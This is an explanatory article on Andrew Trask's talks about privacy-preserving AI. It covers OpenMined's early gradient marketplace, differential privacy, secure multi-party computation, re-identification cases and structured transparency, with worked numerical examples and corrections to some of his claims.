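# Andrew Trask's public lectures and podcast appearances on privacy-preserving AI

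## Who Andrew Trask is and what he said before 2020

Andrew Trask is an American machine-learning researcher who founded OpenMined, a non-profit that builds open-source software for learning from data its users cannot see. In interviews, conference talks and lectures since 2017, he has repeatedly returned to a question he put most plainly in *Privacy Preserving AI*, a lecture at MIT in January 2020: "is it possible to answer questions using data that we cannot see?" Hospitals, banks and phones hold records that could answer many useful questions, but using them normally requires obtaining a copy. Trask wants to get the answers without one.

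### Datasets, models and training

At MIT he compared the question of what tumours look like with the question of what handwritten digits look like. To answer either one with AI, a researcher starts with a *dataset*, a collection of examples recorded in a common form. For the digits, this is thousands of small images of numerals, each labelled with the right answer. A *model* is a mathematical function that turns an image into a guess, using adjustable numbers usually called weights. In *training*, the computer compares the guess with the label, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this very many times.

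A model with a single weight is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose it guesses how often a family visits the doctor in a year by multiplying the number of children, $x$, by a weight, $w$, which starts at 2. One family in the dataset has 3 children and made 9 visits ($y = 9$). The model guesses 6, so the squared error is $(6-9)^2 = 9$. The *gradient* is the slope of that error as the weight changes:

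$$\frac{d}{dw}(wx-y)^2 = 2(wx-y)x = 2(6-9)(3) = -18$$

The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller error. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is $2 + 0.18 = 2.18$, and the guess moves from 6 to 6.54. A large model has billions of weights, and its gradient has one entry for each. Trask's first scheme was a plan to buy and sell gradients.

Trask said anyone can download the digits dataset and a training script and have a working classifier within minutes. A researcher studying tumours must buy scarce, heavily regulated scans, which takes money and therefore a business plan and a partner. He concluded that access to data influences what the field works on, drawing people away from dementia and depression and towards digits. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of access, since tumours would be harder to classify than digits even with the scans in hand (he grants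 that they are complicated), but his point about access doesn't depend on the two tasks being equally hard.

### From Nashville to OpenMined

Trask ran into the problem in his first job, at Digital Reasoning in Nashville. On the technology-politics podcast Computer Says Maybe, he recalled taking an AI course as an undergraduate in 2011, then looking for the one company in the city that did AI. Digital Reasoning specialised in data too sensitive for the cloud. He told the MIT audience that its work covered classified information and investment banks that wanted to prevent insider trading. The software ran behind the client's firewall, and the team in Nashville had to make it work on data they could not look at. Simon & Schuster's publisher biography, *Andrew W. Trask*, lists his role there as researcher and analytics product manager.

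After three or four years he left for a doctorate at Oxford. His supervisor also led the language-modelling team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and DeepMind paid for the degree. About a year later Trask joined that team. According to the speaker's note for *It's Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree*, a seminar at the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, he worked in language modelling from 2017 to 2022 and on DeepMind's ethics team from 2022.

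Trask started OpenMined in the middle of 2017; in the MIT lecture he said it was about two and a half years old. Shortly before joining DeepMind, he had come across homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers while they stay encrypted, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a result barely depends on any one person's record. He describes himself at that point as a man with a hammer looking for a nail, except that he had already spent years working on private data. Specialists in these subjects went to different conferences and rarely spoke to one another. He says he started OpenMined basically to find them.

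He introduced himself on Computer Says Maybe as the executive director of OpenMined, which is now a 501(c)(3) foundation, a tax-exempt charity under American law. The Foresight page and GovAI's *Andrew Trask*, an affiliate page at the Centre for the Governance of AI, both list him as a senior research scientist at DeepMind, but neither entry is dated. He had probably not finished his doctorate by 2026. Foresight describes his thesis as "nearly complete", and a speaking agency's 2026 biography, Speakers Associates' *Andrew Trask*, still lists him as a PhD candidate. Some of the agency's text is old, though, because it also lists an affiliation with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024.

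### Epicenter, January 2018: a market for gradients

Trask gave his first long podcast interview about OpenMined on Epicenter, a show about blockchains and cryptocurrencies. Metacast's directory entry *Andrew Trask* (2018) dates the hour-long interview to 11 January 2018, and Epicenter's *OpenMined* page names Meher Roy and Brian Crain alongside him. Epicenter's show notes describe the problem as a business model in which companies gather their users' data, train models on it and charge for the use of the models. Users lose privacy, a few large firms end up with most of the data, and startups get little. Some data, such as markers for depression, is too sensitive for anyone to collect. Trask's solution was a platform where companies could train models on people's data without seeing it and people had a reason to take part.

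Trask gave his fullest account of that platform in a 2017 interview, IBTimes UK's *OpenMined*. A blog post of October 2017, which retells OpenMined's introductory video, *OpenMined Introduction* (2017), uses the example of a company, AI Inc., that wants a model and three people, Joe, Jane and Jack, who have the data. The design at the time used a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies so that nobody can quietly rewrite it. It also used smart contracts, which are programs stored on such a ledger that carry out agreements by fixed rules.

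1. AI Inc. builds a model with Syft, OpenMined's software library, and encrypts it. It publishes the model along with a bounty. The money sits in Sonar, which OpenMined described as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and Sonar also stores a pointer to the model file.
2. Joe keeps his data in a "mine", his own data store, which checks Sonar for new models. In OpenMined's *Decentralized Machine Learning Client*, the instructions for the early code, people choose which models to train. Working notes that a contributor, anoff (2017), posted as *Open Mined*, add that Joe could set a minimum reward, or let the mine accept jobs automatically according to his preferences.
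3. The mine fetches the encrypted model, trains it on Joe's data and sends back a gradient. The data stays where it is. (Training one model on many separate machines in this way is called federated learning.)
4. AI Inc. keeps some test examples of its own and checks the new gradients against them. Joe's payment depends on how much his data improved the model's accuracy, as Sun Yin (2017) explained in *Introducing Open Mined*.
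5. Jane and Jack add their gradients, later batches building on earlier ones. Sonar then works with a key server, Capsule, to deliver the trained model to AI Inc., a division of labour set out in the wiki entry *OpenMined*.

So Joe holds the data, and AI Inc. pays him for a measured improvement. Who owns the model is less clear. In *OpenMined Introduction*, the model is AI Inc.'s intellectual property, and the encryption is there partly to stop Joe from stealing it. IBTimes UK described a more ambitious goal, in which individuals would keep ownership of the models trained on their data and a share of what those models earn. Trask imagined fifty people training something useful together, with payments to the model's owner made publicly on the blockchain. Sonar, which held bounties, fits the first arrangement, where Joe gets a one-off fee rather than a lasting share.

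Trask told IBTimes UK that he would love to see a revenue stream like a universal basic income, paid to people for a resource they already produce. The article distinguished OpenMined, a planned "Gradient Marketplace", from Ocean, a marketplace for data, and from Numerai and SingularityNET, marketplaces for models. Health care looked like a promising start. American patients have a right to demand their records from every provider, so a patient could combine records that competing hospital networks would not share with each other. Trask said the project did not begin with the blockchain, and OpenMined had no plans to raise money by selling its own token. He wanted a blockchain because a pool of data that valuable needed "hard structures" to keep its ownership spread out.

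### Where the first design was weak

Trask thought the biggest hurdle was persuading consumers to gather their data and take part, not the technology. The technical problems look at least as serious, and OpenMined's contributors had noticed several of them by August 2017.

Gradients can reveal the data they were computed from. In the example of the family with three children, AI Inc. knows that the weight was 2, and once it can read the gradient, it knows that this was −18. If it also knows the number of children, which is easy to find out, it can solve $2(6-y)(3) = -18$ and learn that the family went to the doctor nine times. Real gradients are much longer and the calculation is harder, but *OpenMined Introduction* acknowledges that a sophisticated version of it could rebuild a dataset. Blending many people's gradients before anyone decrypts them would help, but it would also make it harder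 to pay Joe for his own contribution, because someone has to measure the effect of his gradient alone.

Encrypting the model protects AI Inc. from Joe, but it also prevents Joe from inspecting what he is running, so AI Inc. could build the data-recovery trick into the model itself. The proposed fix was for AI Inc. to file a specification with the smart contract for Joe to read before agreeing. That helps only if the encrypted model matches its specification, and the post includes no guarantee that it does.

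The payment rule would tend to give early contributors more than late ones with equally good data, because a model's error falls fastest at the start of training. anoff's notes acknowledge this and say only that people would need to stick around. Another contributor asked what would stop someone from scraping a website and selling other people's data for a larger bounty. The reply was that verified profiles might earn more, which is hard to reconcile with another answer in the same notes, that miners would not be identifiable. Although the project was presented as decentralised, only Capsule could decrypt anything, so everyone had to trust whoever ran it.

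Someone also asked in the notes why homomorphic encryption, which had a reputation for being impractically slow, would work now, and nobody wrote an answer. Trask did give IBTimes UK an answer. He would use homomorphic encryption for small models, which he said were what most datascientists worked with, and secure multi-party computation for large ones. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, but this requires a lot of network traffic. He expected to keep that traffic manageable by having only a few parties share each computation. This is a sensible engineering answer, though limiting the number of parties is somewhat at odds with a market open to everyone.

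### From marketplace to toolkit, 2018 to 2019

The marketplace has no clear end date, but by the autumn of 2018 Trask was presenting something closer to a toolkit. On 11 October he spoke in London at an AI conference run by the publisher O'Reilly and Intel. The announcement, Trask (2018), *Building safe artificial intelligence with OpenMined*, advertised techniques for "secure, privacy-preserving, and multiowner governed" AI, so shared ownership was still one of his topics. His biography for the event, from O'Reilly (2018), puts OpenMined's membership at more than 3,000. It describes the group's work as extending the major deep-learning frameworks, the standard software packages for building models, and does not mention Joe or his bounty.

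Trask's next podcast appearance was on TWIML AI, which reached machine-learning practitioners. The episode, *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Data Science with Andrew Trask*, again used "decentralized" in its title, this time to describe data science. It was recorded at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning research conference, in December 2018 and released on 21 March 2019. According to the brief show notes, Trask explains why OpenMined matters and how differential privacy and secure multi-party computation are used in federated learning.

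Later in 2019, Trask spoke to PyTorch users at the framework's conference. According to its description, his talk, *Privacy Preserving AI*, would cover the basics of federated learning and secure multi-party computation, and how to use PySyft, the library that had grown out of Syft. The PyTorch team also put up $250,000 in grants for people to work on PySyft, a sum Trask mentioned at MIT a few months later when someone asked how much support OpenMined was getting. Part of the money was for "worker libraries" that would run PySyft code on a phone or in a web browser, according to a listing on the OpenMined blog headed *Announcing Chinese Tutorial Translations*, so training on Joe's own device was still an engineering goal after the market around it had faded.

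Trask dropped the blockchain, the bounties and the plan to begin with consumers. At MIT he explained the change in terms of demand. He said hardly anyone cared about privacy in OpenMined's first days, and that this changed completely with the GDPR, the European data-protection law that took effect in May 2018. Organisations that already held data became interested, and he now expected them to adopt the technology first, for commercial reasons. Selling copies of data lowers its price with every sale, but a firm can keep its data scarce by letting customers query it instead. This is close to the reverse of the 2017 pitch, in which individuals were to take the income from data away from companies. Personal control would come later, perhaps through "data banks" that look after people's information as banks look after their money, but he did not expect that for a while.

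Trask kept the core technical idea of leaving data distributed while others draw insights from it. OpenMined's current description of its work, *The missing layer for collective intelligence*, applies this idea through a network that organisations can join or extend for fields such as health care and climate. The hope that people would have a say over what others build from their data also returned years later as attribution-based control, which lets data owners decide which AI predictions their data supports. On Computer Says Maybe, Trask called the problem statements he started with "pretty ill framed" and said that the aim was "actually not about sharing data".

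## The MIT lecture of January 2020: tools for studying data one cannot see

At MIT, Trask said he wanted researchers to be able to get access to private medical data as easily as they install a software package. He asked for a show of hands, expecting that nearly everyone had trained a classifier on handwritten digits, and found that almost nobody had trained one for dementia, diabetes or depression. He spent the first half of the lecture on four tools for closing that gap, presenting each as a fix for a weakness in the previous one.

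### Remote execution and sample data

Remote execution sends a researcher's program to the data, instead of bringing the data to the program as researchers normally do. Trask demonstrated it with PySyft, which at the time extended the PyTorch framework. PyTorch keeps its data in tensors, which are lists of numbers that can be nested. PySyft added the "worker", a place where computation happens, such as a hospital's data centre.

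In his example, the researcher sends the tensor [1, 3, 4, 5] to the hospital with the command `send()` and gets back a pointer, an object that records where the tensor is. She then types `x + x` as if the numbers were on her own laptop. The hospital's machine does the addition and returns a second pointer. The result, [2, 6, 8, 10], stays at the hospital until she retrieves it with `get()`. In real use, the data would be at the hospital from the start, and the hospital would permit only a limited list of operations.

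A researcher who cannot look at the data may not know what a column means, or whether it gives ages in years or months. Trask's second tool was therefore search. Through PyGrid, a platform built around PySyft, the researcher could look for diabetes datasets and read how the hospital had collected them, what the columns contained and what range of values to expect. She could also examine sample rows, which might be written by hand, generated by a model that imitates the data, or copied from the real records. This is enough to write and debug an analysis before running it on the real data.

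Trask said little about what this second step can leak. The highest age in a dataset is one patient's age, and a real sample row is somebody's medical record, so the hospital would have to protect the descriptions as well as the data.

The code he showed is now obsolete. OpenMined's *Privacy-Preserving AI Summary*, a written version of this half of the lecture, has a notice from 18 November 2021 warning that this version of PySyft was deprecated and that programs using it were unlikely to work. Trask also walked through the library in a video for the makers of the TWIML podcast. According to TWIML's *Secure and Private Deep Learning with Pysyft*, he covered remote execution, federated learning and two kinds of encrypted computation. By the time of the video, OpenMined had more than 7,000 Slack members, up from the "little over 6,000" he mentioned at MIT.

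### Differential privacy and the coin-flip survey

Remote execution by itself does not stop the researcher from calling `get()` on the raw records and downloading them. In the next version of Trask's code, a plain `get()` on private data produces an error. The researcher has to pass it a number, epsilon, and receives an answer with random noise added.

To explain the noise, Trask began with a database that has one row per person and a single column of zeros and ones, which might record who has a disease. If a query gives the same answer after John's row is removed, the answer did not depend on John. The *sensitivity* of a query is the largest change in its answer that removing or replacing one person can cause. For a count of patients, the sensitivity is 1.

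Trask then borrowed a survey method from the social sciences, which Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, traces to the statistician Warner in the 1960s. Suppose a sociologist wants to know what share of an audience are secretly serial killers. Each person flips a coin twice where nobody can see. If the first flip is heads, they answer honestly. If it is tails, they answer yes or no according to the second flip. Half the answers are then honest and the other half split evenly, so if $p$ is the true share and 55% say yes,

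$$0.5p + 0.25 = 0.55, \qquad p = 0.60$$

The sociologist learns that about 60% of the audience are killers, but anyone who said yes can blame the coin.

The formal definition makes it possible to measure how good that excuse is. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

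$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

In the survey, a killer says yes with probability $1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4$ and an innocent person with probability $1/4$. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for the answer no, so $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$ and $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016) reproduces the standard proof. A yes triples the odds that the person is a killer. If you thought there was a 1% chance that your neighbour was a killer, his yes raises it to about 3%. If you thought there was a 50% chance, it rises to 75%, so the coin protects him less than Trask's phrase "plausible deniability" might suggest.

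The survey uses *local* differential privacy, in which people add noise before handing over their answers. In *global* differential privacy, a database owner collects the true answers and adds noise only to the result. Trask said the global version usually gives a better trade-off but requires trust in the owner. With 1,000 people and $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, the coin flips add a typical error of about 2.7 percentage points to the estimate. A trusted owner could give the same formal protection with an error of about 0.13 points by using the Laplace mechanism. As Vadhan describes it, the scale of the noise in this mechanism is the sensitivity divided by epsilon.

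The same formula shows that the method suits large counts better than small ones. For a count at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which hardly affects a hospital's count of 4,000 diabetics but is larger than a count of 12 patients with a rare disease. Trask was optimistic because machine learning mostly looks for patterns that hold across many people. He said one could learn that smoking causes cancer without learning who smokes. This is right, but differential privacy protects people less than they sometimes expect. An insurer who already knows that John smokes can use the finding to raise his premium, whether or not John was in the study. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what John's own record adds.

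### Netflix, Massachusetts and removing names

Trask interrupted the explanation to warn against the usual alternative, deleting names and identity numbers and publishing the rest. "By and large, it does not work," he said. He gave two famous examples from memory and got some details wrong, but the main point of each was right.

Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers on 2 October 2006, with numbers in place of names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In Trask's account, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin collected ratings from the film site IMDb two months later, built "the same matrix" and re-identified people with high accuracy. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, did something smaller with IMDb. Its terms of service restricted automated collection, so they tested only a few dozen users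 and found two convincing matches. They called this a proof of concept that implied nothing about the percentage of IMDb users who could be found. (They were also quicker than Trask remembered, and posted a first version of the paper that same October.)

Their stronger evidence came from testing how much an attacker would need to know to pick out individual records in the Netflix dataset. Eight ratings were enough for 99% of records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough, which a colleague could learn in conversation. Trask's claim that each row is its own fingerprint is therefore well supported, although nobody had identified Netflix's customers in bulk.

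The "Massachusetts senator" in Trask's other example was the governor, William Weld. Sweeney (2002) recounts in *k-Anonymity* that she linked a medical dataset covering about 135,000 state employees and their families to the Cambridge voter roll, which she bought for twenty dollars. The voter roll included names, whereas Trask described someone linking several anonymous datasets to one another. Six voters had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code.

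Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, objects that this did not prove the match. The roll listed only about 55% of the city's residents, so an unregistered man could have shared Weld's details. Barth-Jones estimates a 62% chance that Weld was the only man in his district with that birthday. The match was secure because Weld had collapsed in public and newspapers had reported his hospital stay. Barth-Jones also argues that American health-privacy rules have since cut the risk by a factor of thousands. That is a fair objection to treating Weld as a typical patient, but it offers much less reassurance about a dataset like Netflix's, where the film ratings are both the useful part and the identifying part. Barth-Jones's own estimate also left 29% of Cambridge's residents at some possible risk if they were in the hospital data.

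### Epsilon zero and privacy budgets

Returning to the code, Trask said that an epsilon of zero would allow only patterns that had "occurred at least twice", and so were not unique to anyone. This is a mistake. If $\varepsilon = 0$, then $e^{\varepsilon} = 1$, and the output must have exactly the same probabilities whether or not John's record changes. The probabilities must also stay the same as other people's records change one by one, until the whole dataset is different. The output therefore contains no information about the data. Vadhan notes that the definition already stops being useful once epsilon is below $1/n$ for a dataset of $n$ people.

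Trask's description fits another idea, Sweeney's k-anonymity, with $k = 2$. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in it belongs to at least $k$ rows. This is weaker protection. If two men share a birth year and a postal district and both have cancer, an attacker who knows his target is one of them learns the diagnosis without telling them apart.

Limiting each query isn't enough, because a researcher who can repeat a query can average the answers until the noise cancels out. When an audience member asked about this, Trask answered that the epsilons add up, so three queries at 0.1 add up to 0.3. Each query can shift the relative probability of what the researcher sees by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, and independent factors multiply, so the total is at most $e^{0.1} \times e^{0.1} \times e^{0.1} = e^{0.3}$. Steinke (2022) proves the general rule in *Composition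 of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* and shows that no better guarantee is possible in the worst case. If one accepts a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, the total grows more slowly. Trask wanted every project to have a fixed budget that it could not exceed, however many queries it made.

Trask ruled out letting the researcher set the budget, because the researcher has a conflict of interest. A hospital's budget limits only what that hospital releases. If a patient has a scan at two hospitals and each uses an epsilon of 1 on it, anyone who collects both sets of results has had an epsilon of 2, and the bound on the ratio rises from 2.7 to 7.4, even though neither hospital has exceeded its own limit. Trask therefore concluded that people should set budgets for their own information, though he called this aspirational. Steinke points out that the total of 2 holds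 as an upper limit even if the hospitals don't coordinate, and that they have to coordinate only if the patient wants a lower total.

In the question period, Trask said that what was missing was something like the IRS, the American tax agency, to check whether people's privacy budgets were being spent twice. He didn't know whether it would be an app, an institution or something decentralised. Such a body would have to know which hospitals hold a person's records, which is itself sensitive information. Personal limits would also complicate the research. A study would have to add enough noise to meet its most cautious patient's limit or leave out everyone whose budget had run out, and leaving them out could skew the results.

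Institutions have adopted differential privacy without personal budgets. Trask's best example was the US Census Bureau, which was about to use it for the 2020 census. In March 2025, when the American standards institute NIST announced its final guidelines for evaluating such systems, it called differential privacy a relatively mature technology that large firms and the Census Bureau had deployed successfully. NIST also said that a lack of standards still made it harder to use well.

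### Computing on numbers that nobody holds

Three problems remained. A hospital that runs a researcher's model can copy it, which Trask called "a bummer" if the model cost $10 million. Hospitals that do not trust each other cannot combine their data. The researcher also cannot check that a hospital ran the computation she asked for. Trask proposed secure multi-party computation as the answer to all three, and called it the coolest thing he had learned about since machine learning.

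Trask took the number 5 and split it into two shares, giving 2 to Mary Ann and 3 to Bobby. Neither can recover the number without the other's share, but they can still compute with it. To double it, each doubles their own share, and 4 and 6 add up to 10. Models and datasets are large collections of numbers, so their owners can split them in the same way.

Shares this small would reveal something about the secret. If Mary Ann knows that both shares are positive, she can infer from her 2 that the secret is at least 3. Trask admitted to some hand-waving here and said that real shares look like large random numbers, which the parties add modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. With the prime 10,007, which is much too small for real use but easy to follow, Mary Ann might get the random share 7,412. Bobby would then get $5 - 7{,}412 = -7{,}407$, which is the same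 as 2,600 modulo 10,007.

$$7{,}412 + 2{,}600 = 10{,}012 \equiv 5 \pmod{10{,}007}$$

Doubling the shares gives 4,817 for Mary Ann (14,824 less 10,007) and 5,200 for Bobby. Those add up to 10,017, and subtracting 10,007 leaves 10. Mary Ann was equally likely to receive 7,412 whether the secret was 5 or 5,000, so she learns nothing about the secret from her share.

Adding two secrets, or multiplying a secret by a number everyone knows, works like this, with each party calculating alone. Multiplying two secrets does not. If $x = x_0 + x_1$ and $y = y_0 + y_1$, the product is

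$$xy = x_0y_0 + x_0y_1 + x_1y_0 + x_1y_1$$

and nobody holds both halves of the two middle terms. The standard solution, which Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, explain in detail, uses random numbers that a helper prepares in advance. (Trask's code included a "crypto provider" that he skipped over, and this is its job.) The helper picks random $a$ and $b$, works out $c = ab$, and gives the parties shares of all three. The parties then reveal $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, which look random because $a$ and $b$ are, and compute shares of

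$$xy = c + db + ea + de$$

With $x = 5$, $y = 4$, $a = 7$ and $b = 9$, this is $63 - 18 - 35 + 10 = 20$. The result is correct, but the parties had to exchange messages and wait for each other.

Non-linear functions slow the computation even more. Neural networks constantly use one called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the parties have to find out whether a secret is negative. Pentyala and colleagues give an example modulo 256, where the computer stores −5 as 251. If one server holds the share 201 and the other holds 60, the secret is 5. If the other holds 50, the secret is −5, but the first server's share is 201 in both cases. Traditional methods determine the sign bit by bit, with messages at each step. When a student asked about this, Trask agreed that non-linear functions cause the biggest slowdown. He described two remedies: replacing the function with a polynomial,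 which needs only addition and multiplication, or building better comparison methods.

His claim that encrypted training loses no accuracy, because it performs the same computations, is slightly too strong, since polynomials are approximations and the numbers have limited precision. But the loss can be tiny. Pentyala and colleagues kept their predictions within 0.02% of the unencrypted model's.

Security also depends on how the parties behave. If Mary Ann and Bobby secretly pool their shares, they can recover the number 5. Many fast systems assume that everyone follows the instructions but tries to learn from what they see. Trask's third problem, checking that the hospital did as it was told, requires stronger and slower "active" protection, which detects cheating. Even this protection cannot detect false records entered by the hospital. Multi-party computation also does not replace differential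 privacy. As Vadhan points out, this kind of cryptography hides everything except the output, which may itself reveal too much.

### What encrypted computation costs

Trask said that encryption made prediction 13 times slower, assuming two fast machines in Amazon's cloud, and called this "inconvenient but not deadly". He did not name the model or the study. He hoped that specialised hardware would help, as Nvidia's chips had helped deep learning.

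Later measurements vary so much that no single number can replace his factor of 13. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that small networks ran about 50 to 200 times slower under CrypTen, a multi-party computation library for PyTorch, even on one laptop with no network delay. In *MOZAIK* (2026), a test on data from connected devices, the overhead had little practical impact for batches of up to 16 samples, but with 10,000 samples and protection against cheating it reached a factor of about 100,000.

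Some results are now quite usable in absolute terms. *SecONNds* (2025) reports 2.8 seconds for a secure prediction on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a graphics processor, or 3.6 seconds without one. The parties exchanged 420 mebibytes of data, which would be a lot for a phone. Pentyala and colleagues won a competition with a system that scored drug candidates in large batches, averaging under 10 milliseconds per prediction. They reached this speed by designing a model with fewer non-linear steps and writing graphics-processor code to match. The competition's rules also helped, because only the drug was secret, so multiplying by the model's public weights required no messages, and the timing excluded the helper's preparation.

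That is progress for a company that wants to screen molecules, but it doesn't carry over directly to Trask's hospitals, where both the model and the data would be secret. The models are also small. The largest network that *Federated Inference* describes in detail has about 4.6 million weights, while a large language model has billions.

### Federated learning can still leak

Before turning to the social uses of these tools, Trask took a question about Google's federated learning. He described it as basically remote execution, the first tool in his lecture, on a huge number of phones. While a phone is charging on Wi-Fi at night, it uses what the owner has typed to train the model that suggests the next word in a text message. He praised Google for showing that this could work for hundreds of millions of users.

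OpenMined had a harder goal than Google, whose engineers choose one model and one task for a changing set of phones. Trask wanted datasets to stay available in private clouds while researchers arrived with new questions, about diabetes one day and dementia the next. He acknowledged that this gives attackers many more ways in, since the system must handle arbitrary questions about arbitrary data.

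Someone then asked whether federated learning leaks information, and Trask said that it is not a secure protocol by itself. A model can memorise the messages it trained on and reproduce them later, wherever the training took place. OpenMined's summary mentions secure aggregation as one safeguard, which reveals only the sum of many phones' updates to the server. Secret sharing can compute sums efficiently, so this is practical on a large scale. It hides each phone's contribution from the server, but the finished model may still have memorised someone's message. Trask's remedy for this was to add differential privacy.

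## From private data to information flows: the copy problem, 2020 to 2023

In the second half of the MIT lecture, Trask asked what would happen to society if his four tools matured. He began by comparing personal data to sewage. On a ghost tour of Edinburgh, he and his wife had heard how people once threw their waste into the street, where cobblestones helped to lift walkers out of the muck. They did this because of the technology they had, not out of malice, he said, and they wondered why they got sick. He thought people now spill personal data in much the same way, for instance in front of every street camera they pass. Running pipes into every finished building must have sounded laughable, but once someone had invented the toilet, only engineering and adoption were left. He thought privacy technology had reached the same stage.

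One weakness of the sewage analogy is that many companies profit from poorly controlled data and have a reason to resist tighter controls, whereas nobody made money from sewage in the street. A later OpenMined post that uses the analogy, *Yes, privacy is worth the effort. Here's why*, comes close to admitting this. It treats the theory and technology as complete and adds, "Now we only need incentives to drive adoption."

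### Three uses for data that stays put

Trask announced four groups of uses and presented three. The first was open data for science. He recalled his supervisor, Phil Blunsom, telling him on his first day at Oxford that everyone wants to work on models, but the biggest advances have come from new datasets or the ability to process them. As examples, Trask cited ImageNet and the chess computer Deep Blue, which followed the largest open collection of chess games. Hospitals, companies and governments already hold far more data than researchers can use. Trask was working with an Oxford psychologist who wanted to study dementia, but "every hospital has like five cases".

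Two hundred such hospitals would have 1,000 cases between them. Suppose they want only the total, with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$. If each hospital adds its own noise, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, the error in the total is $1.4 \times \sqrt{200}$, or about 20. If the hospitals first add up their counts under encryption and then add noise once, the error stays at 1.4, so studies of rare diseases need both encryption and differential privacy.

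Trask called his second use "single-use accountability". An airport screener looks through everyone's belongings only to learn whether a bag contains anything dangerous. A sniffer dog can answer the same question without revealing anything else, because it cannot describe what it smelled. Trask wanted software to do this for other kinds of monitoring. A classifier that outsiders can audit would scan a video feed, and a person would see only the frames it flagged. He had encountered the problem at Digital Reasoning, where the banks' emails were so sensitive that hardly any of the company's data scientists could work with them.

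How much privacy this saves depends on the rate of false alarms. Suppose 10 bags in 100,000 are dangerous, and the classifier catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff then open about 1,009 bags, of which 1,000 belong to innocent people, which is still much better than opening all 100,000. Trask also listed as a benefit that people could be held accountable in areas that had been "too off-limits" to search. But a search that reveals little private information is easier to justify, so there may be many more searches.

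The third use excited Trask most. WhatsApp delivers messages it cannot read, and he wanted whole services to work like this. He described a visit to the doctor as a computation on two datasets, the doctor's medical knowledge and the patient's symptoms, history and genes.

### Who can read the diagnosis

He wrote this on the board as $z = f(x, y)$, with two people supplying $x$ and $y$. His example was a model that detects skin cancer. The patient, Alice, has a photograph of her arm, $y$, and the hospital, Bob, has the trained model, $x$. The diagnosis is $z$.

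1. Alice splits her photograph into two random-looking shares and sends one to Bob. Bob splits the model's weights in the same way and sends one share of them to Alice.
2. Their machines compute $f$ on the shares. Secure multi-party computation protects both inputs, so Bob doesn't see the photograph and Alice doesn't see the model.
3. Each of them ends up with a share of $z$. If the model gives a risk score of 87 out of 100, then with the small prime used earlier, 10,007, Bob might hold 6,150 and Alice 3,944.
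4. Bob sends his share to Alice. She adds the two to get 10,094, subtracts 10,007 and reads 87. Bob has never had her share, so he cannot read the score.

An audience member assumed that the service provider would have to see the result. Trask first answered in terms of keys, and when that didn't convince the questioner, he drew the shares. Whoever holds the shares decides who can read $z$, and could reveal it to Alice, to Bob for further training, or to the public. He said they would need differential privacy to protect the output only in the public case, because Alice hurts nobody by learning her own diagnosis.

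That is right about Alice's photograph, but $z$ also depends on the model, $x$, so the output can need protection even when Alice is its only reader. If the model were a single weight and $z = xy$, Alice could recover it by dividing the score by her own input. A real model has so many weights that she would need a great many photographs, but a hospital with a valuable model would still have to limit how often she could query it. The model may also have memorised something about the patients it was trained on, a risk Trask had raised a few minutes earlier.

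Trask accepted that such services would raise questions about quality control and would probably need new institutions. Someone else asked how anyone could remove bias from a model they cannot see. He replied that nobody does this by reading the weights anyway. People instead measure how the model treats different groups, which requires setting aside part of the privacy budget.

### The copy problem and its relatives

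Trask told the MIT audience that people had begun to call this kind of arrangement "structured transparency", but that the idea was "not in the literature". He did not yet use the term "copy problem". Both terms appeared that December in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which set out the theory behind the lecture. The name "structured transparency" came from Eric Drexler. Ben Garfinkel, a co-author, had given a talk in 2018 on how to increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks.

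A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who should know what, when they should know it and what they can do with it. This moves attention from data to information flows. The paper builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which people mainly care whether information flows in a way that suits the setting. Trask taught the same ideas in an online course, *Our Privacy Opportunity*. *Society Runs on Information Flows*, OpenMined's notes on the first lesson, gives the example of people who object when Google photographs them in their front yard, though any passer-by could have seen them there. The notes describe "data is fire" as a better metaphor than the popular "data is the new oil", because fire is useful, spreads by itself and does damage that cannot be undone.

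The *copy problem* is that anyone who receives a copy of information can reuse it without technical limit. Laws can punish misuse, but only afterwards and only if someone notices. OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows*, the notes on the next lesson, uses music piracy as an example. The entertainment industry responded with software that stops a computer from playing files its owner hasn't bought, which gives someone else control over that computer. The freedom to copy also protects people by letting them keep what others send them. Trask and colleagues therefore write that the copy problem "can never truly be solved" and arguably should not be.

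The course's account was less careful. According to the notes in OpenMined's *Structured Transparency*, splitting a number into secret shares "solves the copy problem". This is true only while the number stays split, because neither holder then has anything worth copying. Once they combine their shares to reveal a result, anyone who reads it has an ordinary copy. The paper correctly describes the tools as reducing how much anyone has to hand over, without controlling what has already been handed over.

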